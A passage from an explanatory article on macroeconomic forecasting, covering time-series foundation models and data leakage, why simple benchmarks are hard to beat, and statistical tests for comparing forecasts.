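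Carriero and colleagues also combined the two approaches by having a foundation model forecast the Bayesian VAR's errors and adding the result to the VAR's forecast. With Moirai, the combination's median relative RMSE one month ahead was 0.973, against 0.983 for the VAR alone and 0.999 for Moirai alone, and its worst result was 1.14, against Moirai's 1.44. At one month the VAR and the foundation models did well on different series, so each could make up for the other. By six months they mostly did poorly on the same ones, and at twelve months the combination's figure was 0.998, almost the same as the VAR alone.

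### Crises, inflation and bond yields

Other studies are more favourable to foundation models, but each lacks a strong simple benchmark, protection against leaks, or both.

According to Carriero and colleagues, Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang (2026) compared Chronos-2 with Bayesian VARs on small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD variables. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, especially during crises. In the MACROCAST test, however, the Bayesian VAR was less accurate than an AR(1) at most horizons. Carriero and colleagues also list this study among those that do not eliminate both leaks. A leak would help most during crises, since a model trained on data from the 2008 collapse has information that no forecaster had beforehand. The three economists found that further training on a short macroeconomic sample made Chronos-2 less accurate for most variables and horizons. Guerron-Quintana,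 the lead author, also appears to be one of the Chronos-2 developers.

Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2's forecasts of 110 components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025, three and twelve months ahead. They compared them with a seasonal no-change forecast, the simplest benchmark, and with standard univariate methods that automatically select an ARIMA or exponential smoothing model. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as these methods when it forecast one component at a time, and beat them for most components when it forecast related components together. The differences were statistically significant, but all 110 components went through the same rise and fall in inflation, so they provide much less evidence than 110 independent series would. The forecasts were zero-shot, meaning the model was not fitted to these series, but its training data may still have contained information about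 prices after 2021.

BISTRO is a version of Moirai adapted to economics by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. Koyuncu and colleagues trained it further on 4,925 economic series from 63 economies. Training from scratch on those series alone gave weaker results, so Moirai's earlier training on energy, transport and climate data apparently helped.

Koyuncu and colleagues compared BISTRO with an AR(1) and the original Moirai on inflation, unemployment and GDP growth. The test years were 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023 onward, and the training data were all the other years from 1984 to 2024. The model that forecast 2005 had therefore been trained on data from 2006 to 2014. They adjusted for publication delays but do not describe using data vintages, so the forecasts may have benefited from both later years and later data revisions.

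A related BIS article, *BISTRO*, reports that the model correctly forecast that the 2021 inflation surge would persist, while standard benchmarks projected a return to the mean. If that version was trained on the same years, its training data included 2021 and 2022. The Atkeson-Ohanian forecast also projects persistent inflation by construction, so it would have been a more informative benchmark.

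Das, Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models*, tested whether Chronos-2 forecasts better when given related series. They forecast US Treasury yields at ten maturities and the prices of seven technology stocks, 21 and 63 trading days ahead, up to 2025. Their only benchmark was Chronos-2 given one series at a time. For the ten-year yield, the average RMSE was 0.034 percentage points when the model was given all the yields and 0.218 when it was given only the ten-year yield.

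That gap is too large to accept without further checks. The ten-year yield often moves by 0.05 points in a day, so an error of 0.034 over one to three months would be extraordinary. The errors were also smallest for maturities in the middle of the range and larger at both ends, as one would expect from interpolating between yields on the same day. Chronos-2 can accept future values of related series when the user knows them, so future yields may have entered the inputs by accident, although Das and colleagues do not describe this. A no-change forecast would have been a useful check, as it is for exchange rates.

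Das and colleagues discuss leakage but do not rule it out. They argue that leakage would have made forecasts more accurate before 2023 than afterwards, whereas the forecasts were more accurate afterwards. But the later period may have been easier to forecast. They also say that the training data did not include their test series, but note that the original Chronos was trained on some US macroeconomic data.

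### General language models

Economists have also asked chatbots for forecasts. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici for the St. Louis Fed, in which a language model's inflation forecasts had a lower mean squared error than the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. The survey is a stronger benchmark than an AR(1), but the hindsight problem with Stevanović's chatbot forecasts applies here too. Researchers cannot remove later articles from a language model's training text or retrain it up to a chosen date. Medeiros (2026) calls this "the memorization problem".

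The clean solution is to score only forecasts of periods after the model's training ended, but this takes years at the horizons that matter to central banks. By the end of 2027, researchers will be able to score only about three quarterly forecasts made a year ahead by a model released at the start of 2026. Newer models will probably have replaced it by then.

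## Why simple forecasts are hard to beat several quarters ahead

Rich models have also struggled to beat simple forecasts of inflation, GDP growth and exchange rates. When they do, their lead is usually largest for the current quarter and small or gone within a year. For US inflation and output, the lead was much larger before the mid-1980s than afterwards. The rich models that forecast best also tend to have a simple forecast built in, as a Bayesian VAR does through its prior.

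Economists have offered five main explanations: other variables can add little, rich models have too many coefficients to estimate, economic relationships shift, policy removes the movements that forecasters could have predicted, and data arrive late while shocks are unpredictable. Some of these explanations fit the evidence better than others.

### How much other variables can add

The predictable share of an AR(1) series shrinks by a factor of φ² with each quarter ahead, but this limits only forecasts based on the series' own past. Mitchell, Robertson and Wright (2018), in *R2 bounds for predictive models*, found that a series' own behavior also limits how well any other variables can forecast it, even for a forecaster who knows the true model.

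They suppose that a linear economic model, driven by unpredictable shocks, generates the series. If a single predictor lies behind it, the series on its own follows an ARMA(1,1):

y(t) = λ·y(t−1) + ε(t) − θ·ε(t−1)

Here ε(t) is the error of the best forecast from the series' own past, λ is the persistence of the predictor, and θ lies between −1 and 1. The R² of this univariate forecast is the lower bound, because extra information cannot make the best possible forecast worse. The upper bound takes three steps:

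1. Replace θ with 1/θ and multiply the variance of the shocks by θ². The variance and autocorrelations of y stay the same, so data on y alone cannot distinguish the two versions.
2. The shocks in the new version are smaller. A forecaster who knew their past values would have an error variance only θ² times that of the univariate forecast. In practice nobody could know them, because they depend on future values of y.
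3. Mitchell and colleagues prove that the true model's predictor would add nothing for someone who knew these shocks. No model with a single predictor can therefore do better.

One quarter ahead, the ratio of such a model's RMSE to that of the best univariate forecast cannot fall below the absolute value of θ. For models with several predictors, the minimum is lower and equals the product of several θs.

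The trend-and-noise model of inflation is a special case in which λ is zero and θ is one minus the weight on the newest quarter. The estimated θ is 0.28 for 1960 to 1983 and 0.66 for 1984 to 2004. Knowing the right predictor could therefore have cut the one-quarter RMSE by at most 72 per cent in the first period and about a third in the second.

That calculation covers only the next quarter, but the same reasoning extends to later quarters because the predictor's effects on successive changes in inflation add up in proportion to 1 + λ + … + λʰ⁻¹. The table shows the lowest relative RMSE that a single predictor could achieve when forecasting inflation in the single quarter h quarters ahead. The last row illustrates a case where inflation has a trend plus deviations that fade by 10 per cent a quarter.

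| Inflation process | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend and noise, 1960–1983 estimates | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Trend and noise, 1984–2004 estimates | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Trend and persistent deviations (λ = 0.9, θ = 0.95) | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

In the first two rows, the predictor is news that affects only the next change in inflation, so it helps less at longer horizons as further trend shocks arrive. A persistent predictor, which unemployment might be, can improve the next quarter's forecast only slightly, but its small effects accumulate over later quarters. The bounds therefore leave considerable room for improvement one or two years ahead, where rich models have disappointed most. After 1984, the bounds tightened only at the shortest horizon.

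Another result from Mitchell and colleagues makes good predictors look less likely. When λ is zero, the correlation between surprises in the predictor and surprises in inflation in the same quarter must be at least 2θ/(1 + θ²). This minimum is 0.51 for the earlier estimates, 0.92 for the later ones and 0.86 for the illustrative process. Even if a predictor helped only slightly, its surprises would have to track inflation surprises very closely, which seems unlikely for unemployment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that there may be little or no scope for such a predictor in recent data.

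They applied the bounds to quarterly US consumer price inflation from 1961 to 2017, using the trend-and-noise model with drifting variances and a second univariate model that allowed persistent deviations from the trend. The two models gave similar lower bounds, which fell close to zero in the mid-1970s, but very different upper bounds. In those years the trend-and-noise model implied that the right news could have predicted changes in inflation almost perfectly, while the second model implied that no persistent predictor could have helped much. The conclusion depends on which model is right, and the data do not clearly show which one is.

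Real models have more than one predictor, so they could in principle exceed the single-predictor bounds, but one quarter ahead they could do so only if their forecasts were less persistent than those from a single persistent predictor. The Smets-Wouters DSGE model has 16 state variables, but when Mitchell and colleagues simulated data from it, its inflation forecasts were too persistent to exceed the bounds.

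The bounds are not very informative for the other variables. When a series is close to pure noise, as changes in exchange rates are, θ and λ are both near zero and the R² could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The upper bound is also 1 for a pure AR(1), which often describes GDP growth reasonably well. For exchange rates, the Engel-West theorem is a better argument that little is left to predict.

### The cost of estimating coefficients

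Suppose a forecaster estimates a regression with k coefficients on T observations, and the error variance would be σ² if the coefficients were known. With uncorrelated predictors of variance 1, each estimated coefficient has an error variance of about σ²/T and adds that much to the mean squared forecast error. The total is therefore about

σ²·(1 + k/T)

A seven-variable VAR with four lags has 29 coefficients in each equation, compared with two in an AR(1). With 100 quarters of data, estimation error multiplies the VAR's error variance by 1.29 and the AR(1)'s by 1.02. To match the AR(1), the VAR's extra variables must cut the error variance by 1 − 1.02/1.29, or 21 per cent. The table gives this break-even reduction for other cases.

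| Quarters of data | Three-variable VAR, 13 coefficients | Seven-variable VAR, 29 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15% | 30% |
| 100 | 10% | 21% |
| 200 | 5% | 12% |

The formula is a large-sample approximation and understates the penalty when k is a sizeable fraction of T. If the predictors were independent draws from a normal distribution, the factor for 29 coefficients and 100 quarters would be 1.41, and the break-even cut would be 28 per cent.

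The same percentage cut in error variance is harder to achieve at longer horizons. Eight quarters ahead, the best forecast of a series with φ = 0.9 from its own past explains only 19 per cent of the variance. Cutting the remaining variance by 21 per cent means explaining a further 17 per cent of the total variance, almost as much as the series' own past explains. Direct forecasts also have overlapping errors, which usually makes the coefficients on persistent predictors less precise than T suggests.

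Shrinkage reduces the cost at the price of some bias. Take the VAR with 100 quarters at exactly its break-even point, where its 27 extra coefficients carry just enough information to pay for their estimation. Now multiply each extra coefficient by one half:

- The estimation cost falls to a quarter, from 0.27σ² to 0.07σ².
- The forecast misses a quarter of the information in the extra variables, which costs another 0.07σ².
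- The total cost of the extra variables is therefore about half what it was, and the forecast's RMSE is about 5 per cent below the AR(1)'s.

Restraining a model's coefficients can make it beat a simple rule it previously only matched, though not by much. Large Bayesian VARs and factor models probably owe much of their success to this restraint. Without it, a neural network can lose badly to a constant forecast.

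However, estimation error cannot by itself explain why rich models lost their lead in the mid-1980s. The factor model in D'Agostino and colleagues' test used ten years of data in both periods, so its estimation error was much the same, and the benefit of the extra series must have fallen. Exchange rates are a more serious exception to this explanation, because Meese and Rogoff's models forecast worse than the random walk at horizons within a year even with coefficients taken from theory.

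### Shifts in the mean

Relationships estimated on past data may stop holding. Clements and Hendry (2008) argue in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* that the kind of change matters more than its size. In a simulated two-variable VAR, they made very large changes to all the intercepts and lag coefficients but kept the variables' long-run means the same, and the data looked almost the same as before. When they then shifted only the means, by three standard deviations of the shocks, the data changed drastically.

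Most econometric models, including autoregressions, VARs and DSGE models, pull their forecasts toward a long-run mean. If that mean shifts and the forecaster has not noticed, the model keeps forecasting a return to the old one. Clements and Hendry regard this as the main cause of forecast failure, which they define as a forecast being much less accurate than the model's past fit would suggest.

A small calculation gives the size of shift at which a no-change forecast becomes the better choice. Suppose a series follows an AR(1) around its mean with a standard deviation of 1. The mean then shifts permanently by δ, and the forecaster continues to use the old one. For forecasts made after the shift, the mean squared errors at horizon h are:

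- AR(1) with the old mean: (1 − φ²ʰ) + (1 − φʰ)²·δ²
- No change: 2(1 − φʰ)

The AR(1)'s mean squared error minus the no-change forecast's is (1 − φʰ)²·(δ² − 1), so the no-change forecast is more accurate whenever the mean has shifted by more than one standard deviation, at any horizon and persistence. With φ = 0.9 and a shift of two standard deviations, its RMSE is 19 per cent smaller than the AR(1)'s at four quarters and 27 per cent smaller at eight. With no shift, its RMSE is 10 per cent larger at four quarters and 18 per cent larger at eight.

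This fits the record on inflation well. For example, the Smets-Wouters model's inflation forecasts became less accurate when a looser prior let data from the 1970s raise its estimate of long-run inflation. Forecasters who used judgement made similar mistakes. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, plots two-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both were too low through the 1970s and then too high for about two decades.

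The explanation fits GDP growth less well. Quarterly growth varies so much that a fall of half a point or a point in its trend is well under one standard deviation, so using a slightly outdated mean adds little to the forecast error. Over long horizons, however, even small errors in the trend add up. The Economics Observatory gives the example of five-year forecasts of UK productivity, which kept returning to the old trend after it had shifted.

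A common way to make a rich model adapt faster is intercept correction, which adds the model's recent errors to its next forecast. Clements and Hendry (1996) found that VARs in differences can beat models that return to a fixed equilibrium, and that suitable intercept corrections improve the equilibrium models. The corrections reduce bias but can raise the error variance. If the correction is the average of the last four one-quarter errors, and those errors are independent, it raises the variance by 25%, so it improves accuracy only if the bias exceeds half the standard deviation of the shocks.

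Castle, Doornik and Hendry say in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting after Large Forecast Errors* that a run of growing errors with the same sign is probably evidence of a sudden shift. They add a correction straight away, then test whether a shifted mean or a broken trend can replace it. They apply the method to UK consumer price inflation. None of these methods helps with the first error after a shift, which every forecaster makes.

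Rossi's survey stresses that a break in a model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecast accuracy. In Clements and Hendry's simulation, large breaks do little harm to forecasts. Accuracy can also change because shocks become smaller, even if every coefficient that the researcher cares about stays the same. Rossi therefore recommends tracking forecast accuracy over time instead of testing the coefficients for breaks.

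### Unstable VARs in real time

Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Averaging Forecasts from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities*, tested ways of handling instability in small VARs of output, inflation and the three-month Treasury bill rate. They used real-time data and estimated each VAR with about 50 methods, including short data windows, drifting coefficients, intercept corrections and Bayesian shrinkage.

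The benchmarks were an AR(2) for GDP growth and, for inflation, a fixed-variance version of the trend-and-noise model, re-estimated on the latest ten years. The table gives relative RMSEs for average growth and inflation over the four quarters after the current one. The detrended VAR first subtracts a slow-moving inflation trend from inflation and the interest rate.

| Forecast | GDP growth, 1970–84 | GDP growth, 1985–2005 | GDP inflation, 1970–84 | GDP inflation, 1985–2005 |
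|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR in levels | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| VAR with inflation and interest rate in changes | 0.76 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Average of VAR in levels and univariate | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Average of detrended VAR and univariate | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Average of all methods | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

The first two rows are a fair test of the argument about means. A VAR in changes does not pull inflation back toward a fixed level, so it should forecast inflation better than a VAR in levels when the level is moving and worse when it is stable. As expected, its forecasts were more accurate from 1970 to 1984 and less accurate afterwards.

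A forecaster could not have relied on choosing the right version in advance. When Clark and McCracken ranked forecasts by accuracy in each period, the rankings of single models had a correlation of only 0.53 across periods, compared with 0.92 for averages of several forecasts. Among 38 methods compared across all variables and horizons, the average of the detrended VAR and the univariate forecast had the best mean rank, 6.4. The univariate forecast alone had a mean rank of 17.3.

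Averaging a VAR with a univariate forecast is a form of shrinkage, since it moves the VAR's forecast halfway toward the simple one. It also limits the error when a relationship in the VAR breaks down. Estimating the weights from past accuracy by regression was among the worst methods because it brought back estimation error. Estimation error also affects models of the breaks. After a small, recent break, a model that ignores it can forecast better than one that estimates new coefficients from a handful of quarters.

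### Policy that offsets what it can foresee

A central bank that does its job well may make inflation unpredictable. Write inflation, measured from its target, as

π = u + κx + e

where u is price pressure that the bank can foresee, x is economic activity relative to capacity, and e is a shock that nobody can foresee. The coefficient κ is positive, so a stronger economy raises inflation. If the bank uses interest rates to set x = −u/κ, the first two terms cancel and π = e. A regression of inflation on x then finds a slope of zero, even though activity has a real effect on inflation and the bank depends on that effect to control it.

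If the bank offsets only a fraction s of the pressure, then x = −s·u/κ and inflation is (1 − s)·u + e. The regression slope is −κ(1 − s)/s, which is −κ/4 when s = 0.8 and has the opposite sign from κ. A weak economy would go with higher inflation in the data, because the bank slows the economy when it expects inflation to rise. Changes in demand that the bank failed to offset would push the slope back toward κ.

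Edge and Gürkaynak used a similar argument to defend the DSGE model's poor inflation forecasts. Rossi extends it to statistical models in general, arguing that they may be unable to predict a variable because policymakers are targeting it.

The argument fits the pattern across horizons, in which forecasts have some value in the short run and lose it later. Policy takes a year or more to affect prices, so a central bank can offset pressures it expects in a year or two but not those that will arrive next quarter. The argument also fits the decline in predictability after the mid-1980s, if policy improved at about that time.

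This explanation also implies that interest rates should stay predictable, because the central bank has to move them in response to what it foresees. Clark and McCracken's results partly support this. After 1985, their VAR-based forecasts of the Treasury bill rate rarely beat the univariate benchmark in the current quarter, but beat it by up to about 12 per cent one and two years ahead. For the federal funds rate, however, Gürkaynak and colleagues found that a random walk did as well as the DSGE model at every horizon.

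The argument does not by itself explain why Phillips curve forecasts were much less accurate than the naive forecast that inflation will match last year's. If slack had no predictive value and forecasters knew it, the two would be about equally accurate. The Phillips curve forecasts did worse because they used slopes estimated on data from earlier decades, when policy offset less of slack's effect on inflation. The argument also can't explain why simple exchange rate forecasts are hard to beat, since the Federal Reserve does not target exchange rates.

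### Late data and unforeseeable shocks

Coroneo lists late data, later revisions, changing relationships and unforeseeable events among the reasons forecasts fail. Rich systems and professional staff are good at nowcasting, which makes up for some of the delay in the data, but this advantage fades as the horizon lengthens. For a series with φ = 0.9, the value of a better starting point, measured in squared error, falls to 43 per cent of its initial value after four quarters. For GDP growth, with φ around 0.35, it falls almost to zero over the same period.

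Data revisions affect rich models more than simple ones because rich models use more series. If a fifth of the variance in a predictor's first published figures is random error that revisions later remove, those figures explain a fifth less of the target's variance than accurate ones would. But revisions cannot be the main explanation. Simple forecasts are also hard to beat for exchange rates, which are never revised. In the studies by Stock and Watson and by D'Agostino and colleagues, the rich models used revised data and still lost their lead after 1984.

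Unforeseeable shocks can explain why rich models' gains over simple forecasts look small, but not why rich models do worse. Suppose a rich model's mean squared error is 0.64 and the simple benchmark's is 1, so the ratio of their RMSEs is 0.80. Shocks that add 3 to both mean squared errors raise the ratio to 0.95. Larger shocks bring it closer to 1 but never above it.

According to Rossi, growth forecasts for three quarters ahead by Federal Reserve staff and the Survey of Professional Forecasters were roughly right before the recession of 2007 to 2009, but then badly underestimated the fall in growth. She cites a review by Serena Ng and Jonathan Wright, who found that some predictors would have helped, though not the ones that help in normal times. A large dataset may therefore contain a warning that forecasters have no reason to trust in advance.

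### What happened when volatility returned

Macroeconomic volatility rose sharply in 2020, which gives a rough test of these explanations. Higher volatility should help rich models relative to simple forecasts only if the foreseeable part of the movements grows faster than the rest. If every shock grew in the same proportion, all forecast errors would grow by that proportion too, and the relative RMSEs would stay the same.

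| Explanation | Expected effect of higher volatility on rich models | Evidence since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Other variables can add little | Better, if the new shocks have foreseeable effects | Mixed: better for GDP growth, worse for unemployment |
| Estimation error | Better, if the extra variables become more informative | Mixed, for the same reason |
| Shifting relationships | Worse at first, until the models adapt | Mostly agrees |
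| Policy offsets foreseeable pressure | Better, if policy stops offsetting it | Little support in US inflation |
| Revisions and unforeseeable shocks | No general improvement | Mostly agrees |

Unemployment forecasts are the clearest evidence against a general revival. Goulet Coulombe's machine learning models lost their lead over an autoregression in forecasting unemployment because the usual signs of recession proved false. The models' gains on GDP growth are weak evidence for a revival because those gains came mostly from a few very large errors by the benchmark.

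The policy argument implies that slack should have regained its power to predict inflation if central banks were slow to respond in 2021. Peneva and colleagues' Phillips curve showed little sign of this in the United States, even when it used the actual path of unemployment. In the UK, Chen and colleagues' macro forecast did become more accurate than the univariate one after 2020, but mainly because it didn't extrapolate the inflation peak.

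Forecasts that combine models with judgement have done better. Coroneo found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, despite very large errors in recent years, significantly outperformed common time-series benchmarks and were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters. The Bank combines several models and then adjusts the result using outside information, so it is unclear from its record how much the models contributed.

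## How to test a new forecasting model against simple benchmarks

Researchers who propose a forecasting model usually report that it beat a set of rivals. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on which rivals they chose and how many separate forecasts they scored. The usual tests are also biased against rich models in one respect. Statisticians can correct for this bias, but a forecaster choosing between two models may prefer the uncorrected figure.

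### Choosing the benchmarks

No single simple forecast is hard to beat for every variable. The earlier comparisons suggest these minimum sets.

| Variable | Simple forecasts to include | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the next year | Atkeson-Ohanian, trend-and-noise model with drifting variances, the central bank's target | Extrapolation overshoots after a surge, and a constant misses the surge |
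| GDP growth | Historical mean, AR(2) | Growth is not persistent enough for a no-change forecast |
| Unemployment | No change, autoregression with several lags | An AR(1) is weak if noise hides a persistent component |
| Interest rates | No change | It matched the DSGE model at every horizon in 1992 to 2007 |
| Exchange rates | No change, without drift | Adding drift made it less accurate for the yen |

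A model should be tested against several simple benchmarks because any one of them can be weak in a particular period, and nobody knows in advance which. For inflation, extrapolation and a constant forecast fail at different times, so a model that beats both over a full cycle has probably done more than imitate one of them. Researchers should name the benchmarks before they see the results; otherwise they can pick a weak one, or a critic can pick whichever happened to do best. Pretrained models also need separate protection against data leakage, because no choice of benchmark prevents it.

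### Ten and 25 years ahead

The choice of benchmark matters even more at very long horizons, such as the 75 years covered by the US Social Security Administration's projections. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) tested simple models on annual data for ten variables in up to 18 countries, mostly from the 1870s to 2020. This table shows the median AR(1) coefficient for each variable, taken from the 2024 working paper. The last column applies the rule that, for an AR(1) series, the no-change forecast beats the mean only while φʰ is above one half.

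| Variable | Median AR(1) coefficient | Years ahead for which no change beats the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 0.10 | None |
| Equity returns | 0.18 | None |
| Growth of GDP per person | 0.24 | None |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.62 | 1 |
| Money growth | 0.64 | 1 |
| Population growth | 0.81 | 3 |
| Real exchange rate | 0.88 | 5 |
| Short-term interest rate | 0.90 | 6 |
| Investment as a share of GDP | 0.96 | 16 |
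| Long-term interest rate | 1.00 | All |

Lunsford and West treated the first six variables as stationary, meaning they return to a stable average, and the last four as non-stationary. They fitted each model to at least 48 years of data and forecast the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. Their main test was calibration: each model gave a range that should contain the outcome 68 per cent of the time, and they counted how often it did. The table shows the median of that share across series.

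| Model | Stationary, 10 years | Stationary, 25 years | Stationary, 50 years | Non-stationary, 10 years | Non-stationary, 25 years | Non-stationary, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| AR(1) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Random walk | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The AR(1) is reasonably calibrated for stationary variables at 10 and 25 years, as is the random walk for non-stationary ones. The mean model's ranges are too narrow because it treats each year as independent of the last. The random walk's ranges for stationary variables are far too wide, typically 6.6 times as wide as the mean model's at 10 years.

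These results are less secure at 25 years than the medians suggest. For half of the non-stationary results, the random walk's coverage was below 39 per cent or above 84 per cent. Each series contains at most ten separate 10-year forecasts and four separate 25-year ones. Lunsford and West found no model that was well calibrated at 50 years, and they used only the latest data vintage.

A well-calibrated model can still have larger errors than its rivals. At 25 years, the random walk's central forecasts for non-stationary variables were slightly less accurate than the AR(1)'s, even though its ranges were better calibrated. A researcher can score both qualities with the Winkler score, which adds the width of the range to a penalty for each outcome outside it. For a 68 per cent range, the penalty is 6.25 times the distance between the outcome and the range. On this score, the AR(1) and the random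 walk were about equal for non-stationary variables at 10 years, and both were far better than the mean.

### The penalty for estimating coefficients

Many rich models contain the benchmark as a special case. For example, a VAR with every cross-variable coefficient set to zero is a set of autoregressions. Estimating extra coefficients whose true values are zero makes the forecasts worse, so equal accuracy is evidence for the rich model.

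Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, worked out the size of this penalty. Let e₁ be the benchmark's error, e₂ the larger model's error, and d the larger model's forecast minus the benchmark's. Then e₂ = e₁ − d, and

e₁² − e₂² = 2·e₁·d − d²

If the extra variables are useless, the benchmark's errors are unrelated to d, and the first term averages about zero. The second term is never positive, so the larger model should lose by roughly the average of d². The correction adds that amount back:

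g = e₁² − (e₂² − d²) = 2·e₁·d

The researcher divides the average of g by its standard error and rejects the benchmark at the 5 per cent level if the result exceeds 1.645. The standard error must allow for overlapping forecasts, as in the Diebold-Mariano test. In effect, the test checks whether the benchmark tends to be too low when the larger model's forecast is above it and too high when the larger model's forecast is below it.

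Clark and West simulated 48 cases in which the extra variables were useless, so a test at the 10 per cent level should have rejected the benchmark in 10 per cent of samples. In the median case, the ordinary comparison rejected it in about 1 per cent of samples and the corrected one in 8 per cent. Without the correction, a researcher will therefore often miss predictors that do help.

They also forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead for 1985 to 2004, using an AR(1) and a larger model that added the Chicago Fed's index of national activity. When they estimated both on a moving window of data, the mean squared error was 3.89 for the AR(1) and 3.93 for the larger model. The correction was between 1.01 and 1.09, enough to reverse the ranking. The corrected statistic was 2.07, and the test rejected the AR(1) despite its lower raw error.

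### Whether to use the corrected or the raw error

An economist who wants to know whether the activity index contains information about future growth should use the corrected error. A forecaster choosing between the two equations needs the raw error, because next quarter's forecast will also contain estimation error. Clark and McCracken (2010) draw a similar distinction in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* between Kenneth West's approach, which tests how accurate forecasts would be if the true coefficients were known, and Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White's, which tests forecasts as people actually make them, including estimation error.

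Testing whether a predictor is informative and testing whether including it improves forecasts can lead to opposite choices, even with a perfect test. Suppose an extra predictor has variance 1 and a true coefficient b. Including it removes b² from the error variance, but estimating its coefficient on T observations adds about σ²/T. The larger model is therefore more accurate only if |b| is larger than σ/√T, the standard error of the estimate. A predictor with a true effect of half a standard error is informative, and a corrected test with enough forecasts would detect it, but using the estimated equation would make the forecasts worse. In a forum thread titled *Clark-McCracken test*, Todd Clark advised that if the smaller model is the true one, forecasters should expect it to be more accurate and use it.

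A combination of the two forecasts is often better than either. If the forecaster moves a fraction w of the way from the benchmark to the larger model, the mean squared error becomes

average of e₁² − w·(average of g) + w²·(average of d²)

A positive average of g therefore means that putting some weight on the larger model would have improved the forecasts. In the GDP example, the best weight was about 0.48. A simple average of the two forecasts, which needs no hindsight, would have had an RMSE about 3 per cent below the AR(1)'s. So a significant corrected test is a good reason to try averaging the two forecasts rather than discard the benchmark.

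The correction applies only when the larger model contains the benchmark, so it does not apply when comparing, for example, a survey with a no-change forecast. The theory behind it also does not account for data revisions. *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data* (Clark and McCracken, 2007) develops separate results for that case.

### How many forecasts a test needs

At long horizons, the main limitation is the number of independent errors. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.9, similar to that between the errors of the Fed staff and private forecasters. The table shows how many non-overlapping forecasts are needed for a 50 per cent chance that a Diebold-Mariano test detects the difference in their accuracy at the 5 per cent level.

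| True relative RMSE | Separate forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 22 |
| 0.90 | 73 |
| 0.95 | 285 |

Non-overlapping year-ahead forecasts provide only one test a year. Overlapping quarterly forecasts shorten the time needed by about a third, but establishing a 5 per cent improvement for one variable in one country would still take almost two centuries. Adding countries provides some more evidence, although recessions and inflation surges tend to hit many of them at once.

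Short samples can also produce false positives. In Clark and West's simulations of year-ahead forecasts, the tests were unreliable when the sample contained fewer than ten separate forecasts, because the standard error was hard to estimate and the statistics tended to come out too large. *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability* (2026) proposes scaling the statistic by the running total of the differences in loss instead, so the researcher does not have to decide how many months of correlation to allow for. In simulations, this greatly reduced the distortions that grow with the horizon in the usual tests, though it cannot make up for the limited information in a short sample.

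### Many horizons and many variables

A study of five variables at eight horizons makes 40 comparisons. If the new model is no better than the benchmark, about two of them will be significant at the 5 per cent level on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 87 per cent.

Halbert White and Peter Hansen developed tests for the related case of one benchmark and many rivals. The hypothesis is that no rival has a lower expected loss than the benchmark, as *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) explains. The researcher compares the best rival's performance with what the best of that many rivals would achieve by luck. The 2026 paper extends this approach to series with occasional extreme values, which matters for any sample that includes early 2020.

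Quaedvlieg (2021), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, proposed two ways to compare a model with a benchmark across all horizons together. Under the uniform standard, the model must be more accurate at every horizon. Under the average standard, gains at some horizons can make up for losses at others. The average standard suits a user who cares about the whole path, but it can let an excellent nowcast offset poor forecasts a year ahead. For testing forecasts several quarters ahead, it is better to leave the first quarter or two out of the average or use the uniform standard.

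Quaedvlieg's uniform test takes the lowest Diebold-Mariano statistic across the horizons and finds its critical value by resampling the data. The 2023 version of *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, by Monschang, Trede and Wilfling, reports "massive size distortions" in this test. The resampling treats the two forecasts as equally accurate at every horizon. If they were, the lowest of several statistics would usually be well below zero, so even a small positive value can be enough to pass. With four independent horizons, the critical value would be only 0.07. A model that is much better at three horizons and exactly equal at the fourth would then pass 47 per cent of the time, although the test is meant to pass only models that are better at every horizon.

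Monschang and his co-authors correct the test by using the ordinary normal critical value, 1.645 at the 5 per cent level. If the model has no advantage at some horizon, its statistic there exceeds 1.645 at most 5 per cent of the time, so the lowest statistic across horizons can't exceed it more often than that. When they repeated Quaedvlieg's comparison of direct and iterated forecasts with the corrected test, the results were inconclusive. The 2026 journal version confirms that the test has the correct error rate in large samples. With a few decades of data, a good model will often fail it.

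### Performance that changes over time

An average over 40 years can hide the fact that a model was better than the benchmark for 20 of them and worse for the rest, as with Phillips curves, whose relative accuracy changed around 1984. Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published a test for this in 2010. The researcher computes the Diebold-Mariano statistic over a moving window, plots it, and checks whether it ever crosses a critical line. Because this involves checking many windows, the line is higher than the usual 1.96 for a single test at the 5 per cent level. It is about 3.0 when each window covers 30 per cent of the forecasts.

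The plot is useful even when the test doesn't reject its null hypothesis, since it shows whether a model's lead came from one recession. But a 12-year window contains only 12 non-overlapping year-ahead forecasts, so the test can detect only large changes. The results also cover only the past, so a forecaster would still have to guess whether the latest ones will hold.

### A recent claim for the G7

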